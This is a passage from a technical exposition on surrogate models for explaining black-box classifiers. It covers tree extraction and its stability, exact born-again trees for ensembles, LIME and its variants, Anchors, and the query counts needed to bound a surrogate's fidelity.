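Most of the differences are small. The largest is on the dataset with the fewest cases, where a tree grown only on existing inputs would run out of data soonest. The comparison with born-again trees is better evidence that active sampling (choosing new inputs where the tree needs them) caused the differences, because both methods drew inputs from the same fitted mixture. Bastani and colleagues attribute the weaker results of born-again trees to fewer inputs reaching the deeper nodes.

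A small difference in fidelity can lead to a large difference in performance. In a shorter version of the work, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), the extracted tree agreed with the cart controller on 86.8% of test states and the CART tree agreed on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190 and the CART tree earned 35.6, compared with 200 for the original controller. Each push affects the cart's next position, so a few wrong decisions in critical positions can probably ruin a whole run.

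The shorter version also reports two tests of what people can learn from such trees. In one, the researchers trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned as a feature. All ten extracted trees used that feature, and six used it for the first split. In the other, they extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, and gender appeared in seven of the trees. The average predicted grades of male and female students differed by about 0.49 points for those seven forests and by about 0.25 points for the other three, so a feature's absence from the tree does not show that f doesn't use it.

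These results cover only the methods of their time. CART dates from the 1980s, born-again trees from the 1990s, and all three methods grow trees greedily. Vidal and Ferry describe many newer algorithms that search for the best tree of a given size, and cite studies in which these were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy algorithms. A 2025 method called SPLIT optimises the upper levels of a tree exactly and is greedy only near the leaves. Vidal and Ferry point out that analysts could use such algorithms to fit surrogates by training them on f's labels instead of true outcomes.

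### Getting the same tree twice

The analyst draws inputs from Q at random, so a second run may produce a different tree. One tree might split first on income and the other on debt, even though both agree with f equally often. An auditor who saw only one tree could mistake an effect of random sampling for a fact about f.

Bastani and colleagues measured this by extracting ten trees from the diabetes forest and counting how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. With active sampling, 52% of nodes matched at 2,000 inputs per node and 67% at 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. The extra inputs barely helped the born-again trees, presumably because so few of those inputs reached the deeper nodes.

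Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, studied how the choice of a split varies with the sample, and proposed a way of growing trees that makes it more stable. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, present it as a statistical test at each node. Suppose the best split beats a rival by an average of d per input, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one input to the next. A fresh sample of n inputs would reverse the ranking with probability below α if

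$$n > \frac{2\, z_\alpha^2\, \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where z<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for α = 5%. The factor 2 is there because both the present sample and the imagined repeat are random. With several rivals, the test adds up the probabilities of reversal. If the sum is too high, the algorithm draws more inputs and tries again, up to some maximum.

Because d is squared, it takes many inputs to tell apart surrogates that differ only slightly. With σ = 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.01 requires about 13,500 inputs, and detecting one of 0.001 requires about 1.35 million.

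In a simulation with only five features, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker extracted trees from one fixed forest 100 times. They got the same structure every time only when they allowed up to a million inputs per node. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs, and raising the maximum from 10,000 to a million barely changed that figure. An analyst who stops querying when fidelity levels off may therefore stop long before the tree's structure is stable.

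A second experiment shortened an 88-question screening test for severe depression. Even with up to 500,000 inputs per split, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. This tree uses at most five questions and matches the forest's diagnosis about 90% of the time.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) extended the test to other surrogate classes in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* by applying it to whole models rather than single splits. They group many candidate surrogates by structure. Two trees have the same structure if they use the same feature at each split, even if their thresholds differ. They then draw inputs until the best group would probably still be the best if the procedure were repeated. The table shows how many of 100 runs returned the most common structure, first with 1,000 inputs and then with as many as the test required, up to 100,000.

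| Surrogate class | Dataset | 1,000 inputs | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Mammography | 44 | 100 |
| Decision tree | Breast cancer | 11 | 94 |
| Falling rule list | Mammography | 21 | 94 |
| Falling rule list | Breast cancer | 33 | 100 |
| Formula | Mammography | 66 | 83 |
| Formula | Breast cancer | 48 | 95 |

The breast cancer trees were probably unstable because they could split on the radius, perimeter or area of cell nuclei, which carry nearly the same information. For the rule lists on mammography, the most common structure with 1,000 inputs appeared only once in 100 runs with the test, so repeating the small extraction many times and keeping the most frequent result would have picked the wrong list.

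The test accounts only for randomness in the queries. If the bank retrained f on slightly different past applicants, the surrogate might change too, and more queries could not prevent that. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add that stability matters less when an organisation replaces f with the tree, because the tree is then how it makes decisions.

### Exact equivalence for tree ensembles

Fidelity measured on a sample of inputs doesn't show what g does on the others. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) use Breiman and Shang's term "born-again" for the much stricter task of finding the smallest single tree that returns the same class as a given tree ensemble on every possible input.

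This is possible because an ensemble of trees changes its output only at the thresholds of its own splits. If the trees use three different income thresholds and two debt thresholds, they divide the plane into 4 × 3 = 12 rectangular cells, and the ensemble returns a single class throughout each cell. The algorithm can therefore search a finite grid instead of an infinite set of inputs. It works on boxes made of neighbouring cells. A box whose cells all have the same class needs no split. For any other box, the algorithm tries the available thresholds, finds the shallowest tree for each of the two smaller boxes, and keeps the threshold that gives the shallowest tree overall. It stores the answer for every box because the same boxes come up many times.

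The method requires access to the ensemble's structure because the analyst must read the thresholds from it. Labels alone cannot determine them when the features are continuous, because f could return the other class in a narrow band between any two incomes the analyst has queried.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of features, and so does the running time. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10<sup>10</sup> cells. Even checking that a given tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For forests of ten trees of depth at most three, finding the tree with the fewest leaves took at most 18 seconds on five datasets and about 23 minutes on the sixth. A faster version, which guarantees an equivalent tree but not the smallest one, took about a second on the sixth dataset.

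The resulting trees can be far too large to read. The table gives their average number of leaves, and its last column shows the shallowest tree after the researchers removed every split that had no training inputs on one side.

| Dataset | Original forest | Equivalent tree, fewest leaves | Equivalent tree, shallowest | Shallowest, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
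| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO credit | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Pima diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

In theory the gap can be much wider. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves that the smallest ensemble for a task can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. An analyst can always build an equivalent tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For ten trees with seven splits each, the final tree has up to 8<sup>10</sup> − 1 splits, or about a billion.

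Pruning removed most of the leaves in the breast cancer tree, so most of its size came from reproducing the forest in regions with no training inputs. Some of these regions cannot contain a real case. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training input, and its accuracy on new cases fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%, but it is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on all inputs.

Researchers have recently sought guarantees between these extremes. Vidal and Ferry describe two 2026 methods that reduce a tree ensemble to a smaller one and guarantee identical predictions only in plausible regions, such as a region calibrated to contain a chosen share of the data. One method also excludes from its guarantee inputs on which the original ensemble was not confident. The born-again algorithm could be limited to plausible boxes in the same way. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer consider exact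 equivalence typically unattainable for neural networks.

An outsider can sometimes copy an ensemble exactly without seeing its structure, but needs more than labels. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) assume a service that also returns the closest input with a different label, as a bank might when it tells applicants what they would have to change. Their algorithm queries the centre of a box, splits the box where the returned input differs from the centre, and repeats this in each part. It finishes with a box when the service reports that no input in it has a different label, which an ordinary label query cannot establish for a whole region. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds per feature, because the algorithm has to examine every cell when the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard.

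### Rule lists and additive models

The same procedure works for other readable models. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the case. In a falling rule list, the predicted risk also drops from each rule to the next. In Zhou, Xu and Hooker's example for breast lumps, the first rule assigns a 90% risk of cancer to patients aged 60 or over whose lump has an ill-defined margin. Of the remaining patients, those with an irregularly shaped lump get 82%, then those with a spiculated (spiky) margin get 45%, and everyone else gets 6%.

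In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, trees had substantially higher fidelity than rule lists and another kind of rule-based model. The methods for fitting the rule-based models required numerical features to be cut into bins, which turned the cart controller's four inputs into 28. The researchers suspect that this made the rules more likely to overfit, so their lower fidelity may be due more to binning than to the use of rules.

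The rules in a rule set have no order, and each applies independently of the others. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that every path in a tree must share its first conditions with other paths, whereas a rule can use only the conditions it needs. Their system lets the user set a minimum fidelity for each rule and the minimum share of inputs the rule must cover. Some inputs may then match no rule, and a high fidelity score for the rules does not apply to those inputs.

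An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = b + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_d(x_d)$$

An additive model of the probability has one curve per feature, so a reader can look at one feature at a time, and the curves can follow gradual changes that a tree could only approximate with many steps. However, the effect of one feature cannot depend on another. Suppose f gives applicants with low incomes an approval probability of 0.05 whatever their debts, and those with high incomes 0.90 if their debts are small and 0.15 if they are large. Large debts lower the probability by 0.75 for the high-income group and not at all for the low-income group. The additive model uses the same debt curve for both groups, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, while a tree with two splits reproduces f exactly.

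## How a local surrogate is fitted

A local surrogate only has to match f near one input, such as applicant 5 in the loan example. The analyst chooses how large a neighbourhood around that input to use, and this choice can completely change the explanation.

### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method in the EDPS's X-ray example. LIME explains f's output for an input x in five steps.

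1. Describe x by d′ yes-or-no parts that a person can understand. For a text these are the words it contains, and for an image they are super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The description of x itself, x′, is a row of ones.
2. Make n altered copies of x by switching random parts off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches. Each copy has a yes-or-no description z′ and a full version z that f can accept.
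3. Submit each z to f and record the soft label f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from x.
5. Fit a linear function of the yes-or-no parts to the recorded labels, so that copies with larger weights count for more.

The fitted surrogate is the g in the surrogate class G that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\big)^2$$

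Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared disagreement between g and f. The weight is π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/ν²), where D is a distance and ν is the width of the neighbourhood, or bandwidth. With a small ν, only copies very close to x get much weight. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version it is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit on the length of the explanation. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the algorithm picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits g on those K parts by least squares.

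With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image classification by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes because each query to f took longer.

One of the first uses was on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same source, so nobody could have detected the problem from the accuracy figure alone.

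Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits. First, the chosen parts cannot explain some of f's behaviour. If f classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no list of patches can explain why. Second, if f is strongly non-linear even close to x, no linear function will match it there.

### Applicant 5 in tabular LIME

For numerical tabular data, LIME's software turns each feature into a binary one by dividing its range into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. To generate a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin. It samples each feature separately, so it ignores any dependence between features such as income and debt. The binary feature is 1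 if the sample falls in the same bin as x, and 0 otherwise. If k features fall in other bins, the sample's weight is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is the bandwidth.

Suppose applicant 5 is in the top quarter for both income and debt. The table gives invented averages of f for the four kinds of sample, with the weights for the default width.

| Income in top quarter | Debt in top quarter | Share of samples | Weight of each | Share of total weight | Average of f | g |
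|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/16 | 1.00 | 11.7% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| yes | no | 3/16 | 0.64 | 22.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| no | yes | 3/16 | 0.64 | 22.5% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| no | no | 9/16 | 0.41 | 43.3% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The weighted regression starts from 0.52, adds 0.35 for an income in the top quarter and subtracts 0.50 for a debt in the top quarter. The applicant would learn that their high income helped, but their high debt hurt more. This seems a sensible explanation.

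The default width does not make the surrogate very local. Samples that share neither bin with the applicant carry 43% of the total weight, and samples that share both carry 12%. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give the default width as ¾√d for d features and say that it is too large to be truly local. Since the width grows with √d, a sample that differs from x in every feature has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. (Garreau and von Luxburg print the default as √(0.75d), which would raise this weight to 0.51.) As the width ν grows further, each coefficient approaches the average of f over samples in x's bin minus its average over all other samples.

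The procedure uses only the bins of x, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the samples. An applicant just across a bin boundary may get a completely different one.

### One classifier, three slopes

A classifier with a single feature shows the effect of the neighbourhood more clearly. Let f(x) be 1 when x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the analyst wants to explain x = 0.5. They draw inputs from a normal distribution centred at 0.5 with standard deviation σ, and fit an ordinary line without weights. With unlimited queries, the slope of the line is the covariance of the input and the output divided by the variance of the input:

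$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, f(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\sigma\,\varphi(0.5/\sigma)}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\varphi(0.5/\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The covariance comes from integrating (x − 0.5) times the density of X over all x above 0.

| σ | Inputs below 0 | Slope | Value of the line at 0.5 | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.000015 | 1.00 | 0.0000003 | 0.000008 |
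| 0.5 | 16% | 0.484 | 0.84 | 0.075 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.193 | 0.60 | 0.091 | 0.62 |

At σ = 0.1, about one input in 3.5 million falls below 0. An analyst with 5,000 queries would almost certainly see only ones and get a slope of exactly zero, and might conclude that the feature doesn't matter. At σ = 0.5, a fair number of inputs fall just below 0, so the line drops steeply. At σ = 2, more inputs fall below 0, but they are spread over a much longer stretch, so the same drop from 1 to 0 gives a gentler slope.

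All three rows use the same classifier, and each line is the best fit to its own inputs. The slopes differ because a fitted slope depends on the query distribution Q as well as on f. The derivative of f at 0.5 is zero, so even the steepest slope, at σ = 0.5, does not describe f at the point itself.

Measuring fidelity doesn't settle which σ to use. The mean squared error is lowest for the smallest neighbourhood, where f hardly varies and any constant close to 1 would give a low error. But R², the share of the variation in f's outputs that g accounts for, is highest for the largest neighbourhood.

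With two features, the sign of a coefficient can also change with the size of the region sampled. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, trained a neural network on two interlocking half-moons of points. They fitted logistic regressions to its labels on 2,000 points drawn from circles of different sizes around one input. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones.

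### Vanishing features and local error

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME. It studied a simplified tabular version with normally distributed samples, no complexity penalty, and weights that depend on the Euclidean distance between a sample and x. It also assumed that f is linear, with coefficient a<sub>j</sub> for feature j.

Under these assumptions, LIME's coefficient for feature j converges to a<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> as the number of samples grows. The factor c<sub>j</sub> depends on x, the bins and the width, but not on f. Since a<sub>j</sub> is the partial derivative of f with respect to feature j, each coefficient is proportional to that derivative, and features that don't affect f get coefficients near zero.

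The factor can differ a lot between features. For f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although f depends equally strongly on both features. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first remained.

This can happen because c<sub>j</sub> is the weighted average of x<sub>j</sub> over samples inside x's bin, minus the weighted average over samples outside it. If the bin is centred on the weighted samples, the higher and lower values outside it cancel out, and c<sub>j</sub> is zero. For example, if the samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third of the four bins runs from 0 to 0.674. For an input at 0.43, a width of 0.53 centres the weighted samples at about 0.337, the middle of that bin. A user who saw only this explanation could not tell that anything was missing.

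The value g(x) also generally differs from f(x), and more samples do not remove the error. The yes-or-no parts are the same for every input in x's cell (the box formed by its bins), so g is constant over the cell while f varies across it. In this setting, as the number of samples grows, g(x) approaches the weighted average of f over the cell rather than f(x).

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* covers the default weights and any bounded f. In this setting too, features that f does not use get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, and a small change in f's outputs can only cause a limited change in the explanation. The coefficients are also linear in f, so the explanation of a forest that averages its trees is the average of the trees' explanations. But when f is a tree, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that can make the explanation misleading, even though a person could read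 the tree directly.

### Neighbourhoods that are too small

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that LIME can fail when the neighbourhood is small, although one would expect f to be easier to imitate there. When they explained a random forest trained on wine data, every coefficient was zero at a neighbourhood width of 0.1. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 also reordered the features.

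LIME draws its samples before weighting them, so a smaller width reduces the weight of the samples already drawn without bringing any of them closer to x. As the width shrinks, x itself ends up with nearly all the weight, and the regression has effectively one point to fit. The problem is worse when each feature is only the presence or absence of a word or image patch, because even the closest altered copy lacks a whole word or patch.

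Gaudel and colleagues propose S-LIME as a remedy. It draws samples whose distance from x is of the same order as the width and weights them equally. This only works if each part can be partly off, not just on or off, so for images S-LIME dims patches towards black. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f, which is the rate at which f's output changes as each part changes.

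S-LIME does not help if f has no useful gradient. A random forest, like the classifier in the one-feature example, is constant except at its thresholds, so S-LIME also returns zeros when the width is small enough. Gaudel and colleagues recommend a larger width or a rule-based surrogate for such models. They also point out that S-LIME cannot work for text, because a word cannot be partly present.

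### Putting the weights into the sampling

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced another problem, instability between runs, to the same separation of sampling and weighting. They used LIME's default width for images, 0.25, and took the squared distance to be the number of patches switched off. A copy with one patch off then has a weight of e<sup>−16</sup>, or about 10<sup>−7</sup>. For an image with 20 patches, a typical copy has ten off and a weight of about 10<sup>−70</sup>. Only about two random copies in 100,000 have at most one patch off.

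Almost all the samples therefore contribute nothing to the squared disagreement, so the complexity penalty, which in the software favours small coefficients, dominates the fit. The coefficients end up close to zero, and their order depends largely on chance. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the lists of the 20 most important patches from two runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4. This index is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

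Their first alternative, GLIME-Binomial, draws each copy with a probability proportional to its LIME weight and then counts all copies equally. To do this, it keeps each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−1/ν²</sup>). With unlimited samples it gives the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues prove that the estimated coefficients come within ε of their limit with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is of the order of

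$$\text{LIME: } \frac{d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{GLIME-Binomial: } \frac{d^5\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

where d is the number of patches. For 20 patches, the factor 2<sup>8d</sup> alone is about 10<sup>48</sup>. Both formulas give numbers of samples that are enough, and neither shows how many are necessary, so the true gap may be much smaller. At a width of 0.25, even the GLIME formula contains a factor of about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>, whereas in the experiments 200 to 400 samples were enough for stable explanations.

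That experimental result also calls for caution. At a width of 0.25, the formula for keeping patches switches one off only about once in nine million draws, so 400 copies of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all be identical to the original. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, explanations at this width could be stable simply because the samples never varied. Tan and colleagues also found GLIME-Binomial more stable than LIME at larger widths for the same number of samples, and those results are better evidence.

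A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random changes to the image instead of switching patches off. This changes Q, so it converges to a different explanation from LIME's. It also removes the need to choose what replaces a missing patch, a choice that affects LIME's results. For example, if LIME replaces missing patches with black, an important patch that is already black may be scored as unimportant.

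### Anchors

A linear explanation does not tell its reader how far from x it holds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a local surrogate that does. An anchor is a rule, A, that is true of x and nearly guarantees f's hard label. In one of their examples, a credit score of 649 or below is enough for a model of Lending Club loans to predict a bad loan. Two numbers describe a rule, both for altered inputs z drawn from Q:

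$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr_Q[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)] \qquad\qquad \text{coverage}(A) = \Pr_Q[A(z)]$$

The aim is to find the rule with the largest coverage among those with precision of at least 0.95. The search starts from an empty rule, which covers everything, and adds one condition at a time.

1. Extend each current rule by every condition that is true of x and not yet in it.
2. Draw inputs that satisfy each extended rule, and submit them to f to estimate its precision. To save queries, the algorithm concentrates on the rules that are hardest to rank.
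3. Keep the ten most precise rules, and repeat. Among the rules found to be precise enough, return the one with the largest coverage.

Each added condition can only reduce a rule's coverage, so the search moves from general rules to specific ones, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes it. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, reports that estimating coverage can take a lot of computation, so the default software looks for the shortest sufficiently precise rule instead.

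Anchors depend on the neighbourhood, though less than slopes do. In the one-feature example, suppose "x is above 0" is the only condition available. The empty rule has a precision of 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.60 at σ = 2, so the search adds the condition and returns the same rule both times. At σ = 0.1 the empty rule is already precise enough, so the explanation is that f always returns 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well explanations of one case predict f's output on others, using three datasets and three kinds of classifier. Anchors matched f's output on 93% to 100% of the cases they covered, while LIME's coefficients, applied to every case, matched it on 66% to 81%. This comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage because its coefficients are not meant to hold for distant cases. When the researchers used LIME only where its confidence passed a cut-off tuned to match the anchors' precision,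 LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons and anchors covered more in four. The average anchor covered between 1% and 29% of cases.

In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor explanation for an income classifier predicted its output for 43% of new cases, and all their predictions were correct. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases, and 68% of those predictions were correct. For a classifier that predicts reoffending, precision (the share of students' predictions that were correct) was about 98% after one explanation of either kind. After two explanations, precision on reoffending was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME, while precision on income was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME.

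Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary. The income classifier gave one person a probability of 0.57, and the anchor for that prediction needed so many conditions (nine, including age range, occupation and race) that it covers hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more informative in such cases.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

The nine-condition anchor shows a trade-off that applies to every local surrogate. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, the size of the region the surrogate is meant to describe. Shrinking the region usually allows a simpler or more faithful surrogate, but even a perfect surrogate for a tiny region explains almost nothing beyond x. In their experiments on diabetes data, logistic regressions fitted to smaller regions tended to match f more accurately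 and use fewer features.

The analyst can fix any two of these and see what happens to the third. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates over a range of regions and showing how the coefficients change. For the half-moons, this would reveal the change of sign, which a single LIME explanation would not show.

### Non-linear local surrogates

Recent work mostly keeps the region fixed and allows a more complex surrogate. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaces the straight line with a sum of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises steadily on the other. It samples from a ball around x by picking a random direction and then a distance, with probabilities that match a bell-shaped weighting.

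Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON on five datasets, using three classifiers and six widths. Like HF-LIME, LEMON samples from a ball, but it fits a linear function. On average, HF-LIME's root mean squared error (the square root of the mean squared difference between the surrogate and f) was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME came from the change in sampling. The test samples came from the same ball, which favours HF-LIME and LEMON because they fitted their surrogates there.

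The hinges did not always help. For a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width, HF-LIME had an error of 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON. At small widths all the errors tend to be low, partly because f varies little there, as in the one-feature example. R² corrects for this, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) used it to test another design, NDT-LIME.

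NDT-LIME first fits an ordinary decision tree to the samples around x. It then replaces each hard split with a smooth transition, so that inputs just above and just below a threshold get nearly the same output. Finally, it adjusts all the splits together to reduce the weighted squared disagreement with f. In the experiments, f was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the R² of three surrogates on samples around each input. R² does not by itself bound a surrogate's error on unseen inputs. The table also gives each surrogate's stability, which is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs. The similarity is 1 when the features keep the same relative importance.

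| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², NDT-LIME | Stability, linear | Stability, NDT-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
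| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

NDT-LIME had the highest R² on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, Ames Housing, the linear surrogate was clearly better, so f was probably close to linear around most of those inputs. On Digits, NDT-LIME was much less stable than the linear surrogate and still left more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

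Bouyahia and Kalogeratos are only partly right to argue that the smoothed tree remains readable because a person can still follow a path from the root to a leaf. In an ordinary tree a single leaf determines the output, but with smooth splits several leaves can contribute at once, so that path may account for only part of what g returns.

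## How many queries a global surrogate needs

Fidelity figures, such as the 86% to 96% that Craven and Shavlik found for TREPAN's trees, come from a sample of inputs. More queries let an analyst measure fidelity more precisely and choose a better surrogate, but part of the disagreement with f remains however many queries the analyst makes.

Let g* be the member of the surrogate class G that disagrees with f least often under Q, and let ĝ be the member that disagrees least often on the m inputs the analyst has queried. The fitting algorithm may miss both and return some other surrogate, g. The disagreement of g then has three parts:

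$$R_Q(g) = \underbrace{R_Q(g^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R_Q(\hat g) - R_Q(g^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R_Q(g) - R_Q(\hat g)}_{\text{failure to find the best fit}}$$

More queries reliably reduce only the estimation error. To reduce the approximation error, the analyst has to enlarge G, for example by allowing deeper trees. The earlier two-part formula counted failure to find the best fit as estimation error, but fixing that failure requires a better search algorithm.

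Suppose applicants have 20 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely under Q, and f approves an applicant when exactly one of two particular features is "yes". A tree of depth two reproduces f exactly, so the approximation error is zero. But whichever feature the tree splits on first, f approves half the applicants on each side, so no first split has any gain. The greedy algorithm of Bastani and colleagues stops when no split has a gain, so even with unlimited queries it would return a single leaf and disagree with f on half of all inputs.

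### One tree, or all trees at once

Hoeffding's inequality, which Krishnamurthy (2017) states in lecture notes on learning theory, limits how far the average of independent, bounded draws can stray from its expected value. The zero-one loss is always 0 or 1, so for a surrogate that the analyst has fixed before making the queries, the inequality becomes

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R(g) - R_Q(g)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

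Setting the right-hand side to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). To check one surrogate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, the analyst needs ln(40)/0.0008, or about 4,600 fresh queries. This number does not depend on f, the number of features or the kind of surrogate, and the analyst needs only query access to f.

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which g and f disagree on half of inputs and the number of disagreements in a sample varies most. If they disagree on about 5% of inputs, the normal approximation gives about 460 queries for the same precision.

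To cover every tree that the analyst might choose after seeing the labels, one can add up the failure probabilities of all the trees in G. This replaces ln(2/δ) in the formula with ln(2|G|/δ), where |G| is the number of trees. A full tree of depth three has seven splits and eight leaves, so with 20 binary features and two classes there are at most 20<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>8</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> such trees. The formula then gives about 37,800 queries. With 95% confidence, the measured disagreement of every one of these trees is within 0.02 of its true value.

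| Surrogates covered | Features | Number of trees, at most | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed surrogate | any | 1 | 4,600 |
| All trees of depth one | 20 | 80 | 10,100 |
| All trees of depth two | 20 | 128,000 | 19,300 |
| All trees of depth three | 20 | 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 37,800 |
| All trees of depth three | 200 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 57,900 |
| All trees of depth four | 20 | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 74,600 |

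The number of queries needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible trees, so using ten times as many features increases it by only about half. Adding a level of depth roughly doubles the number of splits, and therefore the number of queries.

An analyst who only wants to know how often their tree disagrees with the black box can fit it in any way and then make 4,600 fresh queries. With 37,800 queries, they also learn that no other depth-three tree is much better. The measured disagreement can be up to 0.02 too low for the fitted tree ĝ and up to 0.02 too high for the best tree g*, so the estimation error is at most 0.04. Halving this bound takes four times as many queries, about 151,000.

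If some depth-three tree matches f on every query, far fewer queries are enough. Krishnamurthy gives the formula ln(|G|/δ)/ε for this case, which comes to about 1,500 queries. A tree that disagrees with f on more than 2% of inputs has less than one chance in a trillion of matching f on all 1,500 queries, so even among 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> trees, probably no such tree would. The formula contains 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because one disagreement rules a tree out. If every tree disagreed with f on some queries, the analyst would have to compare how often they disagreed.

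Both worked bounds hold only for inputs drawn from Q. If real applicants follow a different distribution, neither bound limits how often g and f disagree about them. The draws must also be independent, so the bound for all trees doesn't cover a tree grown by active sampling. The analyst can still check such a tree with 4,600 fresh draws from Q.

### Finite VC dimension and the explanation game

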